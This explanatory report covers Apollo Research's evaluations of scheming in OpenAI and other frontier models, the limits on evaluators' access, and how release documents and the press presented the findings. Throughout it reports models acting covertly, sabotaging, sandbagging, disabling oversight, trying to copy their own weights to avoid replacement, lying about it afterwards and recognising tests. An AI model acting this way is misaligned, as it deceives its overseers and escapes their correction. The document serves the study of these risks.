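
The training covered only one narrow kind of covert behaviour. The 26 test evaluations, with more than 180 environments, were deliberately different from the training and included sabotage, sandbagging and reward hacking (getting a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task). According to OpenAI, different researchers built the test environments independently using different methods.

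| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13.0% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Runs whose reasoning mentions being tested | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

The covert action rates in Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) are deliberately conservative. Some runs that looked like deception were confusion, so about six people spent several days reading the models' reasoning and counted only cases where it made the intention plain. Hobbhahn estimated that a looser count would roughly double the rates. The strict rule reduces the risk of accusing a model unfairly, but it misses deception when the model doesn't write down its intention. It also depends on reasoning that people can read, and o3's was often compressed, full of odd vocabulary and long, with the longest example about the length of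 *Macbeth*.

A thirtyfold reduction on unfamiliar tests is large for machine learning, but deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2% on an OpenAI test built from conversations typical of real ChatGPT use. OpenAI cautioned that the figures aren't directly comparable because it measured deception differently there, and said it didn't fully understand why the gain was smaller. One possible explanation is that the models had partly learned to recognise tests.

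The researchers also tested how well the training held up. They first trained a copy of o4-mini to secretly sabotage its successor, then gave it the anti-scheming training. This largely suppressed the hidden goal, but with determined probing they still found cases where the model acted on it. When they gave the anti-scheming version of o4-mini a large amount of further training on tasks such as coding, its covert action rate rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, still far below the rate before anti-scheming training. The researchers hadn't set up any of the models to resist the training, as a model that was really scheming might. Apollo concluded that the method wouldn't be sufficient for future models.

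### When models recognise the test

The o3 study also produced the best evidence that evaluation awareness changes results. Earlier research had mostly compared runs in which a model mentioned being tested with runs in which it didn't, which can't show whether the awareness caused the behaviour. Apollo and OpenAI instead edited o3's reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 had written that it was being tested and had it continue from there, covert actions rose from about 13% to 24%. When they inserted such passages from elsewhere into runs that had none, covert actions fell from about 24% to 18%. These rates come from runs chosen for the experiment, so they can't be compared with o3's overall rate of 13%.

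Part of the improvement after training could therefore come from models recognising the tests more often. But the awareness they put into words can't explain most of it. After training, o3 mentioned being tested in 4.5% of its runs. Even if it would have acted covertly in all of those runs had it not noticed, its covert action rate would have been about 4.9%, still well below the original 13%. Models may also recognise tests without writing it down, and Apollo can't count those cases.

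Models' awareness of being tested has also been rising quickly. Apollo first saw spontaneous awareness in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mentioned being tested in 1 or 2% of runs (Hobbhahn 2025, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*). In an experimental OpenAI model, the rate rose from 2.0% to 20.6% over one large round of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 54% on Apollo's strictest measure and 80% on a looser one. In May 2026, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate it had seen.

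The rise doesn't seem to be one company's mistake. In the o3 study, the researchers filtered every example that mentioned being tested out of the first stage of training, but the awareness came back. Hobbhahn thinks reinforcement learning will tend to produce it, because knowing what a task is really checking is useful for almost any task. In October 2025 he told an audience that he could no longer trust the numbers for Sonnet 4.5 and didn't know what to think of the model.

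Apollo has tried to make its tests more believable. Models noticed when files that supposedly contained another model were far too small, or when the date made no sense, so Apollo corrected those details. Realism isn't always enough, because a model can doubt something true. One test included a successor to o4-mini with a plausible name, but o4-mini insisted that the next model had to be GPT-5, so Apollo had to rewrite the scenario. Hobbhahn expects each fix to work only until models become more perceptive, and worries that some fixes would only stop models from mentioning their suspicions.

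*Scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a LessWrong post by a team of outside researchers, got a different result using a community-built version of Apollo's tests on newer models. The researchers told models either that they were being evaluated or that they were in real use, and compared how often they schemed in each case. The difference was close to zero almost everywhere, even though models told they were being evaluated often said so in their reasoning.

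This doesn't necessarily contradict the o3 experiment. The outside team tested different models, and telling a model it is in real use is a weaker intervention than editing its reasoning, since the model may not believe it. The post has not been peer reviewed, and the team couldn't test most of Apollo's original models. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that awareness of being tested always makes a model look safer than it is.

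The same team also had trouble with automatic scoring. At one point o1 seemed to scheme far more when it thought nobody was watching, but 676 of the 712 affected runs were false alarms. A program had counted an empty starting file as a violation before the model had done anything. In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 reacted to a harmful plan in every run, but the scoring counted a reaction in only 12% of them. The model usually objected openly in its report, and the detector could only register secret actions. Apollo's practice of reading the reasoning by hand would probably have caught the false alarms. But a low covert action rate could still mean either that a model objected openly or that it went along with the plan.

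### What the critics say

In July 2025, a team at the UK AI Security Institute published a broader critique of research on scheming. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers were excited by striking examples and believed that chimpanzees were forming sentences. The effort collapsed when the psychologist Herb Terrace analysed recordings of his own chimpanzee and found that its trainers had been unknowingly prompting its signs.

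Summerfield and colleagues argued that studies of scheming rely too much on anecdotes, often lack control conditions, don't define what would count as evidence, and describe models in language that implies beliefs and intentions. Apollo's December 2024 paper is one of their main examples. They objected to its title, which presents scheming as something current models do, and to its statement that models "understand that they are scheming". They added that the criticisms didn't apply to every study, and that they wanted better research because they took the risk seriously.

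Summerfield and colleagues' most serious objection to Apollo's tests is that the models receive conflicting instructions. A model is told to pursue a goal at all costs and is then shown that its developers want something else. If it keeps pursuing the goal, it may simply be obeying the first instruction. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same conflict with a harmless story, such as a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If models waver just as much in that test, the alarming part of the original result came from its story.

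This objection is a good reason not to treat rates from the strong-nudge setting as a measure of how inclined a model is to scheme, and Apollo agrees that they aren't one. The objection is weaker when a model schemes without the nudge, and weaker still in the no-goal setting, although the test material there also gives the model a reason to underperform. Obedience also doesn't explain why o1 kept denying what it had done. Apollo runs the sandbagging test with and without the threatened consequence, which provides a control. The edited-reasoning experiment, published two months after the critique, is the kind of controlled comparison the critics asked for.

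The criticism about reading models' reasoning is harder to answer, because researchers disagree about whether the chain of thought reflects how a model reaches its conclusions. Apollo relies on it both to confirm deception and to count cases of evaluation awareness. Apollo and OpenAI acknowledged that their results depended on being able to read and trust the chain of thought.

David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, cited the critique as proof that such research was designed to grab headlines. *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, collected replies from researchers, though mostly from those behind other studies rather than from Apollo. Aengus Lynch, who led an Anthropic study in which models blackmailed a fictional employee, defended extreme scenarios as a way to show people what the risks look like. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research,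 an AI safety non-profit, felt that the critique lumped his work in with weaker studies, and it had in fact praised the controls in his paper. Sören Mindermann, a co-author of the blackmail study, wanted more rigour but thought that fast, rougher work would still be necessary because models change so quickly.

Other researchers thought the problem was more fundamental than method. Harry Mayne of Oxford University told Transformer that scheming requires intent, so a model has to be acting of its own accord. José Orallo of Cambridge University said that finding a prompt that produces bad behaviour isn't enough, and that researchers should ask how likely the behaviour is, what makes it more likely and why it happens. Hobbhahn has asked for much the same thing, a "science of scheming" that would let researchers predict whether a training environment will teach a model to scheme. He thinks the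 field is very far from having one.

The UK AI Security Institute, which employed the critics, has found a similar gap in its own tests for misbehaviour. It notes that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its current method might not catch this. In July 2026 Apollo Research wrote that visible misbehaviour was declining in frontier models, but that it wasn't clear whether they were becoming aligned or just getting better at doing whatever they believed their grader would reward. Its new study of that question found that the reinforcement learning that developers use on their production models makes those models seek reward more.

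## On what terms does Apollo get access to unreleased models?

Neither Apollo nor any developer has published a contract between them. The closest public document is an appendix to OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing, which reprints parts of its agreements with organisations that test models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts "illustrative" and doesn't name the organisations that signed them. Apollo's terms are probably similar, since it is one of OpenAI's most regular testers and the post links to Apollo's o1 report as an example of work published after OpenAI's review. But outsiders can't confirm that any particular sentence binds Apollo.

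### OpenAI's published terms

Every outside tester signs a non-disclosure agreement, and in return OpenAI shares information it keeps from the public. The excerpts define confidential information to include anything the evaluator learns about OpenAI's business, products or research while doing the work, the evaluator's own "work product" (what it creates or discovers), and the terms of the agreement itself. So an evaluator that measures how often an unreleased model lies has to keep confidential both the result and the terms under which it got it.

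Confidentiality has ordinary exceptions for information that becomes public through no fault of the evaluator, that the evaluator already had, or that the evaluator gets from someone who is free to share it.

The evaluator may use its results for research, academic publication and teaching, but not commercially. It can't reveal confidential information without OpenAI's express prior written consent, and OpenAI must review and approve the text in writing before the evaluator publishes or discloses anything. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't list acceptable reasons for refusing or set a deadline for answering. OpenAI left out some of the surrounding text, so the full contract may be more specific.

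The contract gives extra protection to "Non-Public Models", meaning any OpenAI model, "including versions and snapshots", that the general public can't use on the date the evaluator wants to publish. Outputs from these models and any work product the evaluator made with them are confidential.

In another excerpt, confidentiality ends two years after OpenAI disclosed the information, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they are trade secrets. It also lets the evaluator disclose what a law or court order requires, provided the evaluator tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This excerpt seems to come from a different agreement, because its parties are a "Receiving Party" and a "Researcher", whereas the other excerpts have a "Supplier", so the two-year limit may not apply to an evaluator on the supplier terms.

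OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or by covering the cost of running its models, though some decline payment. OpenAI says that no payment depends on the results.

### What an evaluator could say on release day

Suppose an evaluator bound by all these terms finds that a checkpoint deceives the user in 4% of runs (an invented figure), and OpenAI releases the model two weeks later.

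On release day the evaluator can repeat anything in OpenAI's system card, because the card is now public. It can also publish its own report if OpenAI has approved it. Without approval it can't publish the 4% figure, because its work product stays confidential even after the model is released. It probably can't announce that OpenAI refused approval either, since a refusal would count as information about OpenAI that it learned through the work.

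OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish without approval if they independently test the released model. The evaluator could repeat the experiment on release day and publish the new result. But users would already have the model by the time they learned of the problem, and the evaluator would lose any special access it had before release. If OpenAI had trained the model further in those two weeks, the new result might also differ from the old one, and the evaluator couldn't publish the comparison.

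On a strict reading, the terms are even tighter, because the definition covers individual snapshots. A near-final checkpoint would still be a Non-Public Model after OpenAI released the version that followed it. Apollo tested near-final checkpoints of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, so on that reading it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose anything about them even after launch. OpenAI evidently allowed some disclosure, since Apollo lists findings for both.

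If OpenAI never releases the checkpoint, the evaluator has no public version to retest. It can't publish its results, and it probably can't confirm that the checkpoint exists. The two-year limit might let it disclose both, if that limit is in its contract and OpenAI doesn't treat the results as trade secrets. But OpenAI went from GPT-4o's system card to GPT-5.6 Sol's in slightly less than two years, so by then the finding would concern a very old model. The public would learn that OpenAI had abandoned a model after a bad test mainly if OpenAI chose to mention it.

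These terms also limit Apollo's promise, made when it launched, to say publicly if its tools proved inadequate for testing a dangerous model. An evaluator on OpenAI's terms could still say in general that its tools were no longer good enough, but it would need OpenAI's permission to name the unreleased model that had shown this or to publish the evidence. The excerpts have no exception for voluntarily warning the public or a regulator, though the full contracts might.

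### Apollo's own rules

In 2023, well before OpenAI published these excerpts, Apollo published a security policy under which everyone involved in a collaboration should be covered by a non-disclosure agreement. Apollo reasoned that leaking a developer's intellectual property could destroy the organisation, hurt the developer and put dangerous technology in the wrong hands.

The policy also restricts sensitive material within Apollo to as few people as practical. Apollo described building internal software that hides which model a researcher is testing and which company made it, so the researcher would see only "model 1".

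For tests that require looking inside a model, Apollo offered developers several arrangements. Its staff could work at the developer's premises, under constant supervision in a room with no outside network connection. A technical set-up could let Apollo run the test without ever holding the model, and possibly without the developer ever seeing the test. Or Apollo could give the developer some of its tests to run, with oversight where needed. This last option protects the model best, but the developer gets a copy of the test, and outsiders have to trust that the developer ran it properly.

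Apollo also sorted its projects into three privacy levels. Anyone may see a public project, all Apollo staff and perhaps some outsiders may see a private one, and only selected people may see a secret one. Each project starts as secret. The director, then Hobbhahn, normally decides whether to relax the level after consulting whoever proposed the project. Apollo said it would err on the side of caution because it can't take a publication back, but it also promised to actively try to publish everything it considered safe.

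In November 2025, a week after OpenAI's post, Apollo Research published updated norms. These keep secrecy as the default and the limits on who knows what, and they add that Apollo removes sensitive information from its publications. Apollo was also working towards certification under ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, two widely used security standards. It said it asks developers to pay fair market value and turns down work if the fee depends on the outcome, consistent with OpenAI's rule on payment.

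Apollo may withhold a result because it worries the result could help someone build or misuse a dangerous system, while OpenAI may withhold one to protect its models and business. Under terms like OpenAI's, a result from an unreleased model becomes public only if both agree. Apollo promised in 2023 to publish whatever is safe, but it can't publish a safe result that OpenAI wants kept confidential.

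The arrangement lets Apollo publish unflattering results. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* gives a longer account of the pre-deployment tests. In those tests, GPT-5 gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations, broke explicit promises not to use forbidden tools, and underperformed on purpose to keep abilities it needed for a long-term goal. Apollo also reported that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3. Readers can't tell whether OpenAI asked for changes before publication.

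### What Apollo gets to see

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers models that are ready or intended for public use, and it gives them more access when a test requires it. For GPT-5, it provided early checkpoints, some of its own test results and versions with fewer safeguards. Where needed, it also agreed not to retain the testers' data. This protects the testers, because a developer that stores the prompts from a test could study the test.

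Apollo has tested both early and final checkpoints, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it also compared the model with pre-release versions. Apollo wrote in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that until recently outsiders often tested the final checkpoint shortly before release. A late checkpoint is closer to the public model, but testing it leaves less time to fix problems. "Pre-deployment" refers only to the public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that the external safety tests of GPT-5 finished after it had already deployed the model widely inside the company.

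Apollo's testing depends heavily on the chain of thought. OpenAI shares it with some testers because some sandbagging and scheming may show up only there. OpenAI doesn't name these testers, but Apollo was very probably one. It found that GPT-5 regularly reasons about the purpose of evaluations, which is hard to establish without reading the chain of thought.

There is less evidence that Apollo gets versions with fewer safeguards. OpenAI says testers of biological and hacking risks used models with and without safeguards, but it doesn't mention scheming tests. An evaluator testing whether a model is inclined to scheme needs the version with safety training, since that training helps form the inclination. For tests of how well the model could sabotage something, the evaluator might prefer a version that never refuses.

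Before late 2026, information about training was even scarcer. OpenAI shared selected test results with outside evaluators, but nobody has published an account of what Apollo learned about the training data or methods behind the models it tested before release.

Developers' main argument for restricting access is security. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists security risks identified through workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Someone could steal the model, reconstruct its abilities elsewhere, tamper with it or learn to bypass its safeguards. An evaluator might also expose something by accident, lose its login details or keep its access after the work ended. Google supported the study, and companies like Google benefit from the restrictions, but Hurel and colleagues argue for managing the security risks so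 that evaluators can get more access. They also note that developers' caution leaves evaluators short of information.

### How long Apollo gets

Apollo's list of release documents gives no testing times. miclchen's collection of published dates has entries for Apollo on only two models, and its figures are less certain than those in the original documents. In the table, "not stated" means that neither the list nor the collection gives a time for Apollo.

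| Model | Public release or document date | Apollo | Other testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | Not stated | METR: 6 days and 12 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 Feb 2025 | Not stated | METR: 7 days |
| o3, o4-mini | 16 Apr 2025 | Not stated | METR: 15 days by OpenAI's account, three weeks by METR's |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Not stated | METR: three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Less than a week | UK AI Security Institute: access from 22 Sep |
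| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 18 Nov 2025 | Not stated | METR: two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Checkpoints on 24 and 26 Jan, length not stated | UK AI Security Institute: 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | Not stated | SecureBio: 2–9 Apr |

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure for Apollo's time with Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic described that round of testing as on "fairly short notice". There were eight working days between the arrival of the second Opus 4.6 checkpoint and the model's release, and Apollo has indicated that it actually had less time than that. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI.

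Where a document gives the length of Apollo's testing, it is less than a week. These cases may not be typical, since nobody has stated how long Apollo had with most of OpenAI's models. METR had between six days and three weeks with the same models, but Apollo may have had more or less. The stated figures can also be hard to compare. OpenAI and METR gave different lengths for the same work on o3 and o4-mini, perhaps because one counted days of access and the other counted the whole project.

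Apollo can get a lot done in a few days because its tests already exist and run largely automatically, but it has much less time to find out why a test gave a particular result. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests, and often find only obvious problems. Short access particularly limits testing for scheming. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, rarely deceived but often recognised the tests, so Apollo needed further experiments to work out whether the recognition explained the good behaviour.

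Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that longer evaluations take up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. The model may also change so much during testing that the evaluator's results no longer describe the version the public gets.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues proposed a scale for comparing arrangements like these. They started from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose signatories have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The code doesn't spell out what that means, although it suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues split access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what information it gets from the developer, and how much time it has. They defined three access levels (AL), each of which includes everything in the level below.

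| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Query checkpoints and helpful-only versions, read the chain of thought, switch safety filters on and off | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data, change how it selects words, see the probability it gives each word | Inspect and change its internal workings, train it towards an objective the evaluator chooses |
| Information | Standing instructions and tools, topics included in and excluded from training, safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests, settings used when the model runs | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, internal access rules |
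| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 is black-box access and might suit a minor update. AL2 is grey-box access, which gives a limited view of the model's workings, and Charnock and colleagues suggest it for a large jump in ability. AL3 is white-box access, for cases where the decision to release depends on the evaluation. They regard AL1 as the minimum under the European code and think developers could already offer AL2.

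The extra access in AL2 includes word probabilities, which can help an evaluator measure rare behaviours. An evaluator that can only run the model and read its outputs would expect to see a behaviour with a 0.3% rate about once in 330 runs, so it might run the test hundreds of times and see nothing. If it can see how likely the model was to choose a particular answer, it can estimate a low rate from far fewer runs. This works best when the behaviour comes down to a single answer, and helps less when a model deceives over dozens of steps, as in many of Apollo's tests.

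Apollo's known access to OpenAI's models before release falls within AL1 for model access, since it has had checkpoints and very probably the chain of thought. Nothing public shows that it could train a model further, see word probabilities or look at internal workings in this routine testing. Every known testing window is far shorter than the 20 business days AL1 requires. Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, for example. Too little is public to rate its access to information. Overall, its documented pre-release tests fall below AL1, the lowest level on the scale.

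Other evaluators were in a similar position. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks, or about 15 business days. Charnock and colleagues thought that no developer had given testers more than 20 business days, though xAI reports giving testers of Grok 4 longer. Charnock and colleagues based their scale on public information and wrote it for tests of dangerous abilities, so it may miss private arrangements and doesn't fit scheming tests perfectly.

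### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

No other developer on Apollo's list has published contract excerpts like OpenAI's. Most of what is known about the other developers' terms comes from the Future of Life Institute's comparison, which relies partly on the companies' own accounts.

Anthropic lets outside evaluators publish independently after it reviews and possibly redacts their text. It gives them access over the internet, with settings that prevent Anthropic from storing their prompts and the model's answers. The evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 sent Anthropic summaries of their early findings so it could try to reproduce them on the tested snapshots and the final version. The comparison does not cover whether Anthropic pays its evaluators.

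Google DeepMind said that for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the deepest access it gave outside testers was black-box with the safety filters off, and the longest testing period was between three and five weeks. It paid the testers for their time and didn't store their prompts or the model's answers unless they agreed to share them. The testers chose their own methods, then gave Google their analyses and raw data. Google's experts judged how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. The comparison lists no right for Google's testers to publish on their own. These terms may not have applied to Apollo's work on Gemini 3.

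The comparison gives no terms for Meta. Apollo's entry for Muse Spark gives no checkpoint, testing time or contract terms either.

OpenAI and Google say they pay, and Apollo says it asks for fair market value, but nobody has published a figure. The published terms also leave out how much notice an evaluator gets, how long the developer may take to review a draft, and who decides when the two sides disagree about what to remove from it.

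### The November 2026 pilot

Apollo negotiated different terms for its work inside OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that frontier developers committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a more limited arrangement with OpenAI on 16 November. Apollo's team will look for models' attempts to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. It will study whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can provoke them, whether they happen when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether reading the models' reasoning could reveal them.

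Apollo will see much more than it would in an ordinary pre-release test. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI will share relevant code, datasets and results from reinforcement learning runs, including the available reasoning and the rewards the models received. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* adds that Apollo will get records of behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring flagged and of the company's interventions.

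This access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

The publishing terms fix some problems with those in the 2025 excerpts. Apollo may explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, whereas the earlier terms made the agreement itself confidential. It will publish two reports, one on training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects what readers can check. Apollo can't publish something it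 learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so.

Readers will therefore at least know when something is missing, though they may still have to accept a conclusion without seeing the evidence.

The pilot falls at different levels of the access scale for time, information and the model itself. Its four-month length meets AL3 for time, and the training records go well beyond AL1 for information. But the published descriptions mention only sending queries to checkpoints, not access to word probabilities or the models' internal workings, so Apollo's access to the model itself may still be at AL1. The arrangement looks deeper under Hurel and colleagues' definitions, which count training data as part of white-box access. Charnock and colleagues treat training data separately from model access because one can't replace the other. An evaluator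 with the full training data could still miss a hidden behaviour that is detectable only by looking inside the model. In the same pilot, OpenAI is letting researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, analyse its models' internals.

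## How do developers' release documents present Apollo's findings?

Most readers see Apollo's findings in a developer's release document, where they take up between one paragraph and about two pages. The five OpenAI system cards below paraphrase Apollo ("Apollo found", "Apollo Research believes") and don't include a statement under Apollo's own name. OpenAI's concluding sentence about GPT-5.5 matches the one on Apollo Research's list word for word, except that it says "Apollo" instead of "we". Because OpenAI reviews what its testers publish, outsiders can't tell who wrote the sentence.

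| Card | Where the Apollo passage is | Length | Results given as | Version tested, according to the passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (Aug 2024) | A section of its own | One paragraph and a table | Dots | Not stated |
| o1-preview, o1-mini (Sep 2024) | External red-teaming | About two pages | Dots | Not stated, plus an earlier version with less safety training |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | External red-teaming | About two pages | Rates | Not stated |
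| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Preparedness Framework, under sandbagging | About 500 words, with tables and figures | Rates | Not stated, plus a helpful-only version |
| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | Preparedness Framework, under sandbagging | About 350 words | Rates | A checkpoint "representative" of the final model |

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for tracking severe risks, sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds safeguards when a model reaches one. Sandbagging is only a "research category", an area that OpenAI thinks needs work but that doesn't meet its criteria for tracking, so OpenAI attaches no threshold to Apollo's results in the cards.

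The sandbagging heading also describes Apollo's work poorly. In the GPT-5 card, the running text under it is nearly all about deception and evaluation awareness. Apollo's own post reports in its summary that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed on purpose to avoid losing abilities, but the card's running text leaves out this sandbagging result. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI kept Apollo under sandbagging and put the UK AI Security Institute's alignment tests in a separate category, on undermining safeguards.

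### o1-preview and o1

The o1 models have two system cards with the same title. In the September 2024 card, OpenAI (2024) rated o1-preview and o1-mini on Apollo's 14 tasks with dots, as it had done in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). Three dots meant that a model passed at least half the tasks of a given kind at the hard level, two dots at the medium level, and one dot only at the easy level. On the tasks where a model had to act on its understanding of itself or others, o1-preview got two dots, while GPT-4o and o1-mini got one. The dots show that o1-preview improved on GPT-4o but not by how much, since a model that barely passed the medium tasks gets the same rating as one that nearly passed the hard ones.

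In one test, Apollo gave the model a goal that conflicted with its developers'. The model then learned either that it would be deployed only if it complied, or that it was already deployed with little oversight. o1-preview sometimes complied in order to get deployed, and wrote that it would work towards its own goal afterwards. OpenAI also reported that o1-preview sometimes altered data to make its actions look aligned, and that the earlier version searched its files for signs of oversight before acting on its own goal. OpenAI printed the same quotation as evidence for both behaviours, but the model in it is looking for oversight, so readers have to look in the appendix for an example of altered data.

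Apollo concluded that o1-preview had "the basic capabilities needed to do simple in-context scheming", meaning scheming that tends to be visible in what the model writes. Apollo subjectively believed that o1-preview couldn't scheme in ways that led to catastrophe, and OpenAI kept the caveat that the tests weren't built to rule this out. OpenAI also printed Apollo's recommendation to start monitoring models' reasoning for scheming in high-stakes settings such as automated AI research, and added that such monitoring still had open problems. The December card includes the same recommendation, but the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 passages include no recommendations.

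In the December card, OpenAI (2024) replaced the dots with rates. The "lied about it" rows give the share of misbehaving runs in which the model deceived Apollo when asked what it had done.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 | o1 without the strong goal nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled its oversight | 0% | 4% | 5% | 1% |
| Lied about it | – | 0% | 98% | 80% |
| Tried to copy itself | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0% |
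| Lied about it | – | 0% | 100% | – |
| Secretly altered data | 0% | 26% | 19% | 6% |
| Lied about it | – | 71% | 99% | 95% |

OpenAI kept the most important caveats to these numbers. It wrote that Apollo had built the scenarios to bring out scheming, so they didn't necessarily resemble ordinary use. Apollo thought catastrophic outcomes were unlikely because o1 didn't seem good enough at acting on its own, though Apollo's tests didn't assess that risk directly. OpenAI also said that Apollo never saw o1's hidden chain of thought and had to prompt the model for short summaries of its reasoning. It didn't say which snapshot of o1 Apollo had tested, only that outside testers had used several between October and early December.

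Apollo published its own 70-page paper on these tests the same day as OpenAI's 42-page system card. The card gives rates only for OpenAI's models, so its readers wouldn't learn that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also schemed in the same tests. Apollo reported that o1 kept up its deception in more than 85% of follow-up questions, while OpenAI wrote that it did so in 99% of cases. The figures probably differ because they count different things.

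The card describes o1's scheming more cautiously than Apollo's list does. On the list, Apollo repeats the card's sentence about o1 using scheming as a strategy but omits the words that limit the claim to Apollo's own scenarios. Apollo also omits its own judgment that a catastrophe was unlikely.

### How the press told the o1 story

The rarest behaviour in the December table, a model trying to copy itself, became part of a popular story that o1 had tried to escape. The titles of early coverage show how this story developed. The Cognitive Revolution's *Emergency Pod*, a podcast interview with Apollo's Alexander Meinke recorded about a day after the release, described o1 in its full title as scheming "Against Users". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum was titled *OpenAI's o1 tried to avoid being shut down and lied about it*, and a news story was headlined *OpenAI's o1 model sure tries to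 deceive humans a lot*. None of these titles mentions that Apollo had told the model to pursue its goal above everything else.

The articles themselves were more careful. The news story, which survives in a reworded copy, reported that o1 behaved this way only when told to prioritise a goal strongly, and that other companies' models could also scheme. It quoted Apollo's opinion that a catastrophe was unlikely. The forum post reprinted OpenAI's table of rates and quoted Apollo's reply to the objection that the model was only imitating evil AIs from fiction. Apollo said a model playing such a role could still do real harm.

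In the test behind the escape story, o1 found memos in which its supposed developers described it as misaligned and planned to replace it with a new model. In 2% of runs, it tried to copy what it took to be its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and overwrite the new model. Without a strong nudge to pursue its goal, the rate was 0%. OpenAI puts "weights" in quotation marks because the files were fakes in a test environment, so o1 never had a chance to escape.

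These behaviours weren't new either. o1-preview, public since September, tried to copy itself just as often and disabled its oversight almost as often. The clearest change was that o1 nearly always lied about these actions when asked, while o1-preview didn't. The claim that o1 "lied about it" therefore has better support than the claim that it was trying to escape. But the 100% figure covers only the 2% of runs in which o1 tried to copy itself, and OpenAI didn't report the number of runs.

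Coverage of o1-preview had already confused Apollo's tests with OpenAI's own. *Openai o1 model research safety alignment*, apparently a copy of a story in The Verge, describes Apollo as testing for cases where a model gives false information despite having reason to doubt it, and then gives a rate of 0.38% for o1-preview. That figure came from OpenAI, which had used GPT-4o to search about 100,000 answers to artificial ChatGPT prompts for deception. Most of the flagged cases were invented references and similar errors, whereas Apollo was testing what a model does when its goal conflicts with its developers'. OpenAI had reported both a few pages apart in the same system card.

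### GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 card reports more than 4,600 runs of Apollo's 26 evaluations. GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of them and o3 in 8%. According to the card, Apollo could read GPT-5's internal reasoning, though OpenAI limited how much it could request at a time, and Apollo also tested a helpful-only version of the model. OpenAI's post on external testing left both points about access open.

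The helpful-only version deceived in 28% of runs, which shows that the tests can detect frequent deception in a model closely related to GPT-5. The result also suggests that the ordinary version's low rate depends heavily on safety training.

OpenAI warned that Apollo's rates don't predict behaviour in ordinary use, because the tests try to elicit deception. It also repeated its own estimate from conversations representative of real use, in which an automatic monitor flagged 2.1% of GPT-5's responses and 4.8% of o3's as deceptive. The monitor counts many minor kinds of deception, so its rates mean something different from Apollo's. But GPT-5's rate was about half of o3's on both measures, which makes the comparison between the two models more credible.

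Apollo Research's own post gives lower rates, 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3. Apollo attributes the difference to a stricter definition of deception in one environment, a programming task that is impossible to complete. GPT-5 deceived in 57% of runs there under the old definition and in 2.1% under the new one. Apollo calls the revised overall figures "slightly lower", but GPT-5's fell by more than a third. The anti-scheming study that Apollo and OpenAI published that September gives a third rate for o3, 13%, so no single figure shows how deceptive o3 is. The ratio between the models changed much less, and GPT-5's rate is still about half of o3's under the new definition.

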